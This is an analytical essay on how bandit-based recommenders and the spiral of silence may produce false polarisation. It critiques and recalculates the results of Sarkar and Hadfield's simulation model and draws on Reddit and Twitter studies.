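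*Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) introduces CLUB, an algorithm that discovers groups of users from their behaviour, whereas the Yahoo team had to decide in advance how to describe users. CLUB begins by linking all users to each other, as if everyone had the same tastes. It keeps a separate estimate of each user's preferences and removes the link between two users when their estimates differ by more than uncertainty can explain. Users who are still connected, directly or through a chain of others, form a cluster. When CLUB makes a recommendation, it pools the records of everyone in the user's cluster, so one member's response can change what the others see. It also adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does.

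Pooling could make small political differences matter much more. A user who speaks in A with probability 0.51 and in B with probability 0.49 sees A in 56% of the first 1,000 rounds if UCB1 learns from that user alone. If it learns from 1,000 such users together, it recommends A in about 96% of their million combined rounds. A user in the cluster who prefers B will also see mostly A, at least until CLUB has enough evidence to move them out.

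How much a platform gains from grouping users depends on the material. *Graph Clustering Bandits for Recommendation* (Li, Gentile and Karatzoglou, 2016) used data from four websites to compare a single bandit for all users, a separate bandit for each user, and bandits shared by clusters of users. On Yahoo's news data, where many people wanted the same stories, the single bandit did quite well and the separate ones were almost as poor as random choice. On data from the bookmarking site Delicious, where users had many different niche interests, the single bandit did badly. A system designed only to maximise engagement has a reason to divide its users when their behaviour differs, and the Yahoo data suggest that it doesn't always differ much, even with news.

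The 2016 comparison also showed that CLUB concentrates on the few very active users and responds too little to everyone else. Someone who rarely visits leaves so little evidence that CLUB cannot tell them apart from their cluster, so their recommendations depend mainly on what more active people do. The researchers' improved version, GCLUB, occasionally splits a randomly chosen cluster in the early stages and tended to beat the other methods on all four datasets.

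### Where platforms use bandits

Sarkar and Hadfield justify using UCB partly by calling bandits a mainstay of recommender systems. Platforms do use bandits, but most documented uses are narrower than the one in the model.

Recommender systems commonly use bandits to find out which new items deserve an audience. A new video has no record of engagement, so a system that relied only on past responses might never show it to anyone. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes a test on Reels, Facebook's short-video service, in which the arms were videos. The method approximates Thompson sampling with a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty. In live experiments, it increased both user traffic and engagement efficiency.

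Other companies use simpler rules. According to *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, an overview for practitioners, the music service Spotify has used a method called ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best record but picks at random a small fraction of the time. Spotify limits the random picks to the 100 items that another model ranks as most relevant, which keeps bad recommendations rare. The media company Schibsted uses a bandit to reorder suggestions from several recommenders and mixes in 5% random items.

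ε-greedy can perform well despite its simplicity. If it picks at random 10% of the time and has already identified A as better, it recommends B in 5% of rounds indefinitely, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But in the example with a gap of 0.2, UCB1 recommends B more often than that for roughly the first 5,000 rounds. In simulations of 100,000 rounds by Auer and his co-authors, a version of ε-greedy that explored less over time almost always did best when well tuned, but its performance fell quickly when it was not.

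Clustering bandits were harder to put into use. Mahadik, Li and colleagues reported in *Fast Distributed Bandits for Online Recommendation Systems* (2020) that existing versions became too slow to deploy as the numbers of users and items grew. Their version spreads the work across many computers and ran almost nine times as fast as the best earlier distributed method. The results show that clustering is feasible at scale, but they don't show that any social platform uses it to recommend communities.

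One person's behaviour can affect another's recommendations even without clustering, because platforms usually train one prediction model on everybody's data. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) describes how this distorted experiments on a working recommender, in which engineers gave a bandit to only one of two groups of users. The group with the bandit received the poor recommendations that exploration involves, while the other group benefited from what the shared model learned. To compare the groups fairly, they had to train a separate model for each.

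Unlike UCB1, X's main ranker adds no bonus for uncertainty to its weighted sum of predicted actions. A feed may still show unfamiliar material for other reasons. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared recommended videos with users' histories and found that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30–50% of the videos. This finding describes the content of the feed, which many different algorithms could produce.

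Partisan sorting does not require a bandit, and a ranker that doesn't explore could sort people faster than UCB1 does. If it correctly predicted that a user would speak with probability 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and had room for only one recommendation, it would recommend A 100 times out of 100, compared with 70 for UCB1. The ranker could also make the early mistake described above and keep recommending B, unless data from other users corrected it. Real feeds have room for many posts, and some platforms limit how much of one kind they show, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example.

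## Why moderate users may choose silence

In the bandit examples, each user had a fixed probability of speaking in each community. A recommender can learn these probabilities without knowing why people speak or stay silent. One old explanation is that people judge how many others agree with them and keep quiet if they think they are outnumbered.

### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann turned this explanation into a theory in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). She assumed that most people fear isolation more than they trust their own judgement, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining ground. People who think their side is winning speak confidently, while people who think it is losing say less. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking.

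To test this, Noelle-Neumann's institute asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972, it put the question to people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of those who welcomed the prospect, 53% wanted to join the conversation, compared with 28% of those who feared it, although the fearful group was much larger. Political interest alone does not explain the gap, which appeared both among people interested in politics (67% and 43%) and among the rest (34% and 16%).

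But on two of the surveys' twelve topics, the minority was at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long dispute can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who no longer mind being isolated.

Later research has found that people are slightly more willing to express an opinion when they think others share it. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between perceived support for an opinion and willingness to express it was 0.10, so perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly.

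Some studies have found no support for the spiral of silence theory. Fuchs and colleagues (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, ran a survey to test the theory and found that readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether people thought they were in the majority. Few studies have tested whether silence grows over time, as the theory predicts. Matthes's *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence* used three rounds of a survey about unemployment to relate changes in the opinion climate to changes in what people expressed, and found support for the theory.

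Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for the effect in political Reddit forums. They asked members to imagine a discussion where nobody had yet expressed their view, and to rate how likely they were to post it from their main account. Members said they would probably post in 47.2% of cases when they thought most of the forum agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they did not. Feeling outnumbered was associated with more silence, but even members who felt they were in the majority expected to stay silent about half the time. The final sample was small, with 439 answers from 58 people in twelve forums, and the study measured expected rather than actual behaviour.

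Noelle-Neumann's theory is about people who feel outnumbered, whether their views are moderate or extreme. If they fall silent, a community looks more united than it is. The forum r/politics may be an example, since Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the links posted there leaned liberal, while 58.6% of its active members called themselves liberal. False polarisation instead requires moderates on both sides to fall silent while extremists on both sides keep talking.

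### What a user gains by speaking

Sarkar and Hadfield produce that pattern with a game. Each user has a fixed private opinion, o, from 0 to 1 on some proposal, and anyone at 0.5 or above approves of it. In their example, a ban on animal testing, someone who supports a total ban without reservation is at 1, and someone who supports it but would prefer an exception for life-saving drugs is lower.

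The user meets another user at random and chooses a rhetorical intensity, γ, from 0 for silence to 1 for extreme abuse or threats. If the other person's intensity is g, a user who approves of the proposal expects this utility, or net benefit, from speaking:

u = n·o·λ_in·γ^(1−g) + (1−n)·o·λ_out^g·γ − α·γ

The first term is the benefit from meeting someone on the same side. The user believes that a share n of the population approves, so they expect this to happen with probability n. The factor λ_in, which is greater than 1, is the boost from agreement. The exponent 1−g, where g is the ally's intensity, increases the benefit of speaking mildly when the ally is more forceful. For example, if the user's intensity γ is 0.25 and the ally's is 0.5, then γ^(1−g) is 0.5, twice the user's own intensity.

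The second term is the benefit from meeting an opponent. Because λ_out is less than 1, this benefit shrinks as the opponent becomes more forceful. The last term is the burden of speaking, which includes time, stress and any penalties from the platform. For a user who disapproves, 1−o replaces o, and n and 1−n swap.

Suppose n = 0.5, λ_in = 2, λ_out = 0.5 and α = 0.7, and a user at 0.6 speaks with intensity 0.25 to someone whose intensity is 0.5. The two benefits are 0.30 and 0.05, and the cost is 0.175, so the net benefit is about 0.18. A user at 0.9 who spoke the same way would get about 0.35.

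The difference arises because opinion strength multiplies both benefits of speaking but not the cost, so moderates face the same cost as extremists and benefit less. Most of the model's results follow from this assumption. It is reasonable for someone who is lukewarm about a ban, but less so for someone who cares passionately about a compromise, because the model treats a moderate position and a weak feeling as the same thing.

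### When everyone stays silent

Let v stand for how extreme an opinion is. It equals o for people who approve and 1−o for people who disapprove, so it runs from 0.5 for the most moderate to 1 for the most extreme. Setting the slope of the utility function to zero gives the user's best response, which is the intensity that pays most against an intensity of g:

best γ = [n·v·λ_in·(1−g) / (α − (1−n)·v·λ_out^g)]^(1/g)

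Any result above 1 counts as 1. The formula doesn't work when g is 0, because 1/g is then undefined. But if the other person is silent, the utility function itself becomes much simpler:

u = γ·[v·(1 + n(λ_in − 1)) − α]

If the expression in square brackets is negative, any speech leaves the user worse off and silence is best. Universal silence is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by being the only one to change. This is Theorem 1 in Sarkar and Hadfield, which they prove for a population divided equally between the two sides. Everyone staying silent is an equilibrium if and only if

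average v < α / (1 + n(λ_in − 1))

With n = 0.5 and λ_in = 2, the right-hand side is α/1.5. If α is 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, so a population with an average extremity of 0.55 could remain silent. If α is 0.7, the threshold is 0.467, and no population can be below that because v is never less than 0.5. With these values of n and λ_in, universal silence is possible only if α is more than 0.75.

This conflicts with the paper's own illustration. Sarkar and Hadfield plot best responses for users of different extremity, with α given as 0.7 in the caption, and describe the most moderate users as answering silence with silence. But at α = 0.7, those users gain 0.05 per unit of intensity when the other person is silent, so their best answer is the most extreme rhetoric available. The paper also describes users with v = 0.6 as answering silence with an intensity of about 0.4. That cannot be their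 single best answer to complete silence, because their utility is then a straight line, which is highest at one end. The caption probably gives a different α from the one used for the curves. The theorem doesn't depend on the plot, and its proof gives the threshold stated above.

The paper's explanation of the theorem also mistakenly says that the threshold rises when people believe more of the population shares their opinion. In the formula, a larger n lowers the threshold. With α = 0.9 and λ_in = 2, a user who approves and expects a silent partner needs an opinion of at least 0.72 to speak if they think a quarter of people agree with them, but only 0.51 if they think three-quarters do. The formula makes better sense, because having more allies makes speaking more rewarding. It also agrees with Noelle-Neumann, since people who feel outnumbered need stronger opinions before they will speak.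 The same sentence and caption appear in Sarkar and Hadfield's earlier preprint.

Below the threshold, universal silence is one equilibrium but not always the only one. For example, if α = 0.9, the average v is 0.58 and the other values are unchanged, two average users would both speak with an intensity of about 0.19 if each expected the other to. Whether such a population stays silent depends on what its members expect of each other.

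### From an average user to individual people

Theorem 1 concerns an average user and gives a condition under which everybody is silent. Sarkar and Hadfield read it instead as a condition under which moderates are silent while extremists talk. Their reading is right for individuals who expect a silent partner, because people above the threshold speak and people below it do not. But once some people speak, others can no longer expect silence. The best response to any intensity between 0 and 1 is above 0, because the first small amount of speech brings a net benefit, so nobody would be completely silent.

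The simulations therefore need another rule for deciding who is silent. Each user works out the equilibrium intensity for two average users, then chooses the best response to it given their own opinion. Anyone whose best response is below 0.3 counts as silent. The simulations use α = 0.5 and α = 0.6. When α = 0.5, Theorem 1 cannot produce universal silence, because its threshold is below 0.5 for any λ_in greater than 1. All the silence in that case comes from the 0.3 cut-off.

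The table shows the results of this procedure with α = 0.7, λ_in = 2, λ_out = 0.5 and two equal sides. The columns differ only in how extreme people believe the average person is.

| Person's own extremity (v) | Intensity if they believe the average is 0.65 | Intensity if they believe the average is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

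More extreme people speak more forcefully in both columns. The person with an opinion of 0.60 speaks if they believe the average is 0.65 but stays silent if they believe it is 0.80. A false belief about others' opinions can therefore silence someone whose own opinion has not changed.

Silence can then sustain the false belief. In the earlier example, the five opponents are at 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and the five supporters are at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. The true gap between the averages of the two sides is 0.46, and the average extremity is 0.73. If everyone starts with correct beliefs, only the people at 0.45 and 0.55 stay silent in the model, and the gap among those who speak is 0.55. Even if everyone takes what they hear as the truth, nobody else falls silent.

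If the same ten people start out believing that the average extremity is 0.80, those at 0.40 and 0.60 fall silent as well. The gap they hear is then 0.67, which implies an average extremity of 0.83, so the silent people have no reason to speak. The same opinions can settle into either pattern, depending on people's initial beliefs. A viewpoint organisation has some power because it can influence those beliefs.

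The result depends on the cut-off. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.3, all ten people would speak from either starting point, and there would be no false polarisation. Sarkar and Hadfield describe low intensities as mild expression, so the rule treats some calm speakers as silent. One could defend this by arguing that people with so little to say don't bother to post, but the paper offers no evidence for setting the cut-off at 0.3.

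### Who spoke in six new Reddit communities

Silent people leave no posts, so testing the model requires knowing who is reading. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) created six private forums and recruited all their members. They advertised on Reddit, surveyed the people who responded, and admitted 520 participants in the United States. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, they posted 20 political statements in each forum, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and surveyed members every week.

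The researchers randomly assigned participants to forums. In two forums, they offered $2 for each day a person wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In two others, they reminded members to be civil and turned on Reddit's automatic filters. The remaining two had neither.

Of the 520 participants, 331 wrote comments. They wrote 5,819 in total, an average of about 17 each, and the most active person wrote 114. Some of the others took no part after joining, so the researchers counted people as lurkers only if they wrote nothing but answered at least one weekly survey.

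Lurkers were more likely than other members to see their group as toxic and polarised, and less likely to see it as respectful or knowledgeable. They also found the discussions less enjoyable and less constructive. Age, gender and other demographic characteristics did not significantly predict who lurked.

Among people who commented, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and those who said they often commented online. But the strongest predictors of writing a lot were seeing the group as polarised, the discussion as toxic and the other members as ignorant. In other people, these same impressions were associated with silence.

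The discussions were quite civil, with comments averaging 0.11 on an automated classifier's toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A group's measured toxicity had a correlation of only 0.15 with how toxic individual members thought it was, so people in similar discussions had very different impressions of them. Oswald and colleagues found that people were less likely to comment in groups with higher measured toxicity, and that those who perceived more toxicity than the classifier measured were also less likely to comment.

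Lurkers behaved as Sarkar and Hadfield would expect of people who anticipate harsh rhetoric and see little benefit in speaking. The heavy posters are harder to explain. In their model, people at every level of extremity speak less forcefully when they expect more force from others (see the table above). Heavy posting does not directly contradict this, since people can post often without posting aggressively, but nothing in the model would make a hostile discussion attractive.

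The results also don't establish whether people's impressions of the discussions affected their participation or the reverse. The researchers measured these impressions during the discussions, and someone who had already decided not to comment might later have blamed the atmosphere. People who comment often also have more chances to receive a rude reply. Comparing measured toxicity with participation avoids biased impressions, but that comparison rests on only six groups.

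The payments provide firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Paying people made participation more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same number of comments and close to 1 if one person writes nearly all of them. In the game's terms, the money made up for part of what users lose by speaking. Oswald and colleagues considered the effect small for a payment as generous as $2 a day. Its size suggests that the money didn't outweigh many people's reasons for silence, or that they didn't think about commenting in terms of what they might lose.

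The civility reminders did not make participation more equal. There was little toxicity for them to reduce, and the researchers did not punish people who ignored the reminders. Neither treatment made the comments less toxic or changed political attitudes compared with the untreated forums.

Across all six forums, members moved slightly to the left over the four weeks and felt less hostility towards the other party. They also reported less trust and less interest in politics. The study had no comparison group without discussion, so political events during the month may explain these changes.

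Receiving upvotes was associated with more commenting the next day. A small early difference in popularity could therefore grow into a large difference in participation. It could also make two groups with similar members develop differently, so comparisons with only two forums on each side warrant caution.

### Whether moderates are the silent ones

Oswald and colleagues do not report moderate opinion as a predictor of lurking. They cite several earlier studies in which the most active posters held more extreme opinions than the general population. That pattern is consistent with rational silence, but it could also arise because people with extreme opinions are more interested in politics. In the experiment, participants who were more interested in politics commented more.

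The experiment was not a strong test of the difference between moderates and extremists, because its participants were mostly liberal and mostly agreed with one another, whereas the theorem assumes two sides of equal size. Right-leaning participants were less likely than others to drop out, so dropout does not explain the liberal majority.

In the Reddit experiment, commenters who saw a larger distance between their own attitudes and the group's wrote more comments. Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory predicts the reverse, except for the hard core. The answers Zhao and colleagues collected also conflict with the Reddit result, but the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues asked whether people would post a particular opinion, while the Reddit experiment counted how much people wrote once they had started. Feeling outnumbered could deter many people from a first comment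 and still lead a few to write a great deal.

Both studies support the narrower claim that the people who speak may not represent the people who read. They provide less support for the claim that the missing speakers are moderates on both sides. In r/politics, the links lean towards the side that already has the most members, so the distortion favours the majority rather than both extremes. A link to a liberal newspaper is also weak evidence of how extreme the person who posted it is.

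### Attacks, approval and having nothing to add

Sarkar and Hadfield assume that harsh words from the other side make speaking less worthwhile, and in their model a forceful opponent reduces a user's own intensity. Evidence from Twitter complicates this. In *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) studied 79,800 conversations and found that people who received toxic replies were more likely than those who did not to keep taking part and to reply toxically themselves. The analysis allowed for how active and visible the accounts were, but people who attract abuse may differ in ways it did not capture, such as how much they enjoy arguing.

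The response also depends on the target. In the same study, victims with verified accounts were less likely to continue the conversation. *The Chilling* (2025) found that journalists took significantly longer to respond after toxic replies from attackers, who appeared to coordinate with one another. A journalist with a professional reputation has more to lose from a public quarrel than an anonymous user does. The game gives everyone the same α, so it cannot represent that difference.

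The game also treats everyone on the same side as an ally. A supporter at 0.55 gets the same λ_in from a supporter at 1 as from another moderate. In practice, people may fear their own side more than the other one. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, Magu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Reddit users about gun policy discussions. Interviewees hesitated to contradict their group's norms because they feared downvotes and losing their peers' approval. Pseudonyms made some feel freer, but others feared attacks from strangers who did not feel bound by face-to-face politeness.

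A rival model in *Spiral of Silence* (2025) includes neutral users instead of assigning everyone to one of two camps. If there are only a few neutral users, their posts please a small audience and meet with indifference or mild hostility from partisans on both sides. They can stay silent even as the platform becomes less toxic, because too few readers appreciate their posts. This may describe some real moderates better than a model in which half the population is always on their side.

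Many people also stay silent for reasons unrelated to conflict. Some participants in the Reddit experiment said they had nothing to add, and some found the quality of the discussion intimidating. Zhao and colleagues note that people may visit a forum only to learn, or may not post because someone else has already expressed their opinion. The game partly accounts for that last reason, since an ally's forceful speech reduces the user's need to speak. But someone who is busy or not interested enough to write looks the same in the data as a frightened moderate. The difference matters for any attempt to correct false polarisation, because making a forum friendlier won't help people who never wanted to post.

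Someone who is silent in one forum may speak in another. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) found a great deal of political talk in Reddit forums devoted to other subjects. A moderate who avoids r/politics might discuss taxes in a personal finance forum, and a study of only political forums would miss those comments.

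## What happens when a UCB recommender rewards speaking

In Sarkar and Hadfield's game, a moderate who believes other people are extreme may stay silent, but might speak if they thought others were less extreme. In the second half of the model, viewpoint organisations can influence these beliefs, and a recommender decides which organisation each user hears from. The recommender uses the bandit algorithm UCB1 and receives a reward when the user speaks.

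### Participatory and ideological organisations

Participatory organisations want more people to speak, while ideological ones want to shift expressed opinion. Each kind has a reward that runs from −1 to 1:

participatory reward = 2 × (share of users who speak − 0.5)

ideological reward = 4 × (average opinion of the supporters who speak) − 3

The ideological formula is for an organisation that favours the proposal. The two goals conflict in the earlier example of ten people, where the five supporters are at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. If all ten people speak, the participatory organisation gets the maximum reward of 1 and the ideological one gets −0.08. If only the two most extreme people on each side speak, the participatory reward falls to −0.2 and the ideological reward rises to 0.70. The ideological reward would be higher, at 0.80, if only the supporter at 0.95 spoke.

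An ideological organisation therefore gains by silencing the moderates on its own side, which it can do by portraying both sides as extreme. Moderates then expect forceful speech from both allies and opponents, and in the game this makes them less willing to speak. A participatory organisation portrays both sides as moderate, so that people expect a mild discussion and join in.

Users ignore a signal that is too far from what they already believe, which limits what either organisation can say. Sarkar and Hadfield calculate which signal within that limit earns each organisation the most over time. If people believe that the average opponent is at 0.4, the ideological organisation's best signal is about 0.2 and the participatory one's is close to 0.5. If they believe that the average supporter is at 0.7, the ideological organisation signals almost 0.9. If they believe that the average supporter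 is at 0.8, the participatory organisation signals as near to 0.6 as it can. The one exception is that when people already believe opponents are close to 0, the ideological organisation portrays them as milder, because otherwise even its extreme supporters might fall silent.

The ideological organisation earns more from signals about opponents than from signals about its own side, so most of its messages are about opponents. Sarkar and Hadfield connect this to a 2021 finding by Rathje and colleagues that social media users are much more likely to share posts about political opponents.

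The ideological reward is a questionable description of real advocacy groups. It depends only on how extreme the speaking supporters are, so one supporter at 0.95 yields a higher reward than a thousand who average 0.9. A group that wants to influence a legislator would usually prefer the thousand. Many real organisations probably want both numbers and intensity, which would give them less reason to silence their moderates.

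Before adding a recommender, Sarkar and Hadfield simulated 100 users who all heard from the same organisation for 100 rounds, and repeated this ten times. They also ran the simulation with no organisation, so users learned only from each other. Participation was highest with the participatory organisation, lower with none and much lower with the ideological one, which also produced the most exaggerated beliefs about the other side. This is good evidence that, within the model, the organisations' messages change who speaks.

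Some of the model's other results are less stable. In these simulations, heavier penalties for forceful speech, such as a strict moderation policy might impose, made beliefs about the other side less accurate because they deterred moderates more than extremists. *Dynamics of Polarization Under Normative Institutions and Opinion Expression Stewarding* (Sarkar 2024), an earlier version that Hadfield co-wrote, found the reverse under an ideological organisation, where lenient moderation led to more extreme beliefs because it let more moderates speak and the organisation responded by exaggerating further. The two versions use different formulas for the benefits and penalties of speaking, so even the direction of this effect depends on details that nobody has measured.

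### One round of the simulation

The full model has three organisations: a participatory one, an ideological one that favours approval and an ideological one that favours disapproval. Each round has six steps:

1. For each user, UCB1 picks either the participatory organisation or the ideological organisation on that user's side.
2. The organisation sends the user a signal about one of the two sides, and the user updates their belief about that side.
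3. The user works out how forcefully it would pay to speak. They speak if the answer is above 0.3 and otherwise stay silent.
4. A user who speaks joins that organisation's community, where other members can see their opinion.
5. Members observe what others in the community have said and update their beliefs again. The participatory community contains both sides, and each ideological community contains only one.
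6. The organisation that UCB1 picked earns a reward of 1 if the user spoke and 0 if not.

Users cannot look for an organisation themselves or refuse the one they get, and someone who only reads never becomes a member.

As in the earlier example with two communities, UCB1 would pick the participatory organisation in about 94 of 100 rounds for a moderate who speaks only after receiving its signals. For an extremist who always speaks, it would alternate between the two communities. The ideological communities therefore fill up mainly with people who would have spoken anyway.

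UCB1 also doesn't account for how a recommendation affects later rounds. If an ideological signal in round 10 convinces a user that opponents are vicious, and the user stays silent in round 11 after a participatory signal, UCB1 counts the silence against the participatory organisation. A recommender that planned ahead might avoid ideological organisations, since participation in the earlier simulation was highest when everybody heard from a participatory organisation.

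### What the communities looked like

Sarkar and Hadfield ran the model with 100 users for 100 rounds and measured the communities during the second half, after UCB1 had time to learn. They report the results for supporters and say that opponents showed the same pattern.

| Supporters | Own opinion | Belief about opponents | Belief about supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the participatory community | 0.666 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
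| In the ideological community | 0.703 | 0.180 | 0.707 |
| Silent | 0.516 | 0.161 | 0.907 |

Members of the two communities hold similar opinions. Their averages differ by 0.037 on a scale where supporters' opinions can range from 0.5 to 1. A random member of the ideological community has a more extreme opinion than a random member of the other community only about 59% of the time.

Their beliefs differ far more. Participatory members think the average opponent is fairly close to neutral, while ideological members think the average opponent rejects most of the proposal. The silent supporters are almost neutral themselves but have the most extreme beliefs about both sides. Only members observe a community, so the silent supporters never see anything there that could correct their beliefs.

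Sarkar and Hadfield express these differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Between the ideological and participatory communities, d is 0.34 for opinions, −2.5 for beliefs about opponents and 100 for beliefs about supporters.

A d of 100 would be bizarre in a study of people, but here it reflects how little the simulated users' beliefs vary. The averages differ by only 0.207, but members' beliefs about their own side have a standard deviation of 0.001 in the participatory community and 0.002 in the ideological one, and dividing 0.207 by about 0.002 gives 100. The standard deviations are this small because simulated users who apply the same rule to the same kind of signal end up with practically the same belief. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same difference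 would give a d of about 2. The large d is therefore no reason to expect an enormous effect on real platforms. The statistical significance that Sarkar and Hadfield report for the difference in opinions also means little, because anyone can make a simulated difference significant by running more rounds.

The tiny spreads are also puzzling. Extremists who alternate between organisations would belong to both communities and would probably have mixed beliefs. Either few users switched during the second half of the run, or each new signal largely erased the effect of earlier ones. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with how UCB1 treats people who always speak. If the second is right, UCB1's failure to look ahead would matter less. The paper does not explain how it counts a user who has joined both communities.

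### How few users were silent

The paper does not report how many users were in each group, but its effect sizes allow an estimate. The spread used in Cohen's d is normally an average of the two groups' spreads, weighted towards the larger group. The published values imply that about 54% of the supporters in the results were in the participatory community, 43% were in the ideological community and 3% were silent. Rounding makes the first two figures rough, but the silent group must have been small.

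With about 50 supporters in the population, 3% is one or two people at a time, so the averages for silent supporters depend on very few simulated users in each run. The low figure also shows that UCB1 was effective at getting users to speak. Even among supporters with opinions between 0.50 and 0.54, who make up about one in seven supporters, most must have spoken.

This weakens the link between the recommender and false polarisation. If 97% of supporters speak, the average opinion they express must be close to the average opinion supporters hold. With the estimated group sizes, the two averages differ by less than 0.01. An outsider who read all the communities would get an almost accurate impression of public opinion. Someone who read only the ideological ones would see only slightly more extreme opinions.

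The exaggerated beliefs must therefore come mostly from the organisations' messages. Opponents never speak in a supporter's ideological community, so its members learn about them only from the organisation. The participatory community is clearer evidence, because its members can see supporters whose opinions average 0.666 yet believe the average supporter is at 0.500, the lowest value a supporter can have.

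### The true averages

Sarkar and Hadfield compare these beliefs with what they call the true average opinions, 0.4 for opponents and 0.6 for supporters. Those numbers are settings used to generate the population, and the population's actual averages are different.

The simulation draws each opinion from one of two bell curves, chosen with equal probability. The curves are centred on 0.4 and 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. They overlap so much that about 31% of the people drawn from the lower curve have opinions above 0.5, which makes them supporters in the model. Across the whole population, the average opinion is about 0.33 among opponents and about 0.67 among supporters. These averages change by only about 0.01 depending on how the simulation handles the few draws below 0 or above 1.

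The true average for supporters cannot be 0.6, given the other results. The two communities average 0.666 and 0.703, so silent supporters, who average 0.516, would have to make up at least 44% of all supporters to bring the average down to 0.6. The estimated group sizes give an average of 0.68, which agrees with the recalculated figure.

The population has a single peak at 0.5, so neutral opinions are the most common, although Sarkar and Hadfield also call it bimodal, or two-peaked. Two equal bell curves combine to form two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which here would be 0.4. These centres are 0.2 apart.

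The recalculated averages change several conclusions. The participatory community is typical of supporters as a whole, although the stated average would make it look more extreme. The ideological community is about 0.03 more extreme than supporters as a whole, instead of 0.10. Ideological members still exaggerate how extreme opponents are, but by 0.15 instead of 0.22, and they are nearly right about their own side.

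The largest change is in the perceived gap between the two sides, which is the difference between a supporter's beliefs about supporters and about opponents. The true gap is 0.34, not 0.2.

| Supporters | Perceived gap | Error if the true gap is 0.2 | Error if the true gap is 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the participatory community | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| In the ideological community | 0.53 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
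| Silent | 0.75 | +0.55 | +0.41 |

With the stated averages, participatory members have a much more accurate picture than ideological members. With the recalculated averages, the two groups are about equally wrong, in opposite directions. Participatory members think the two sides are only about a third as far apart as they are. This is expected because a participatory organisation is rewarded for making people seem moderate, whether or not they are. Someone might still prefer this mistake because it encourages people to speak and may reduce hostility, but a legislator who relied on it would underestimate how much people disagree.

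The silent supporters' beliefs are badly exaggerated on either calculation, so this part of Sarkar and Hadfield's account still holds after the correction, although it concerns very few users.

### What the recommender adds

UCB1 learns only whether to recommend the mixed community or the one-sided community that matches the user's side. It never offers a supporter the organisation that favours disapproval, or an opponent the one that favours approval, so something outside the bandit has to identify each user's side before the first round. The separate ideological communities are therefore not evidence that UCB1 learned to divide people by political side.

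This restriction can produce segregation by itself, as measured by the Gentzkow–Shapiro index, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the two sides are equal in size and the recommender chooses between each user's two options with equal probability. Supporters would spend half their rounds in a community where half the members are supporters and half in one where all of them are, so the average share of supporters in their communities would be 0.75. For opponents, it would be 0.25. The index would therefore be 0.5, even though the recommender had learned nothing. If it picked at random from all three organisations instead, the index would be 0.

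UCB1 might even reduce segregation slightly compared with a coin flip. In the model, participatory signals make speaking more attractive, so UCB1 should recommend the participatory organisation at least half the time to almost everyone. The estimates fit this expectation, with more supporters in the mixed community than in the one-sided one.

A simulation with a random recommender would show what UCB1 adds, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one. A rough calculation can stand in for the missing comparison, assuming that supporters below 0.54 speak only after participatory signals and that all other supporters always speak.

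| Recommender | Average opinion in the participatory community | Average opinion in the ideological community | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.025 |
| UCB1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The UCB1 row is close to the published averages of 0.666 and 0.703, so the calculation probably captures most of what happened. If so, more than half of the small difference in opinions would appear even if the recommender learned nothing. Moderates fall silent when they hear from an ideological organisation, so they never join its community, no matter how the recommender chose that organisation. UCB1 adds to the difference by sending those moderates to the participatory community more often.

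The pattern does not depend on UCB1 either. In the 2024 version, Sarkar used a simpler recommender that started with equal probabilities and then picked each kind of organisation in proportion to how many of its signals the user had accepted. Users accepted a signal if it was believable and left them willing to speak. The ideological communities again had more extreme opinions and more distorted beliefs about the other side. The population in that version was very different, with opinions tightly clustered around 0.3 and 0.7 and almost nobody near 0.5. The same pattern therefore appeared in both a divided population and a mostly moderate one, which gives the model some support.

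The simpler rule could still treat people differently. As with Thompson sampling, an early lead can grow by chance, so two extremists who accept every signal might end up hearing mostly from different kinds of organisation.

### Comparisons in other simulations

Baselines matter because communities can split without a recommender. *Segregation Before Polarization* cites models in which users see random content but still divide the network by quickly dropping and replacing the accounts they follow. The paper defines a random recommender as its baseline, but its main simulations cover only recommenders that match users by opinion or shared connections.

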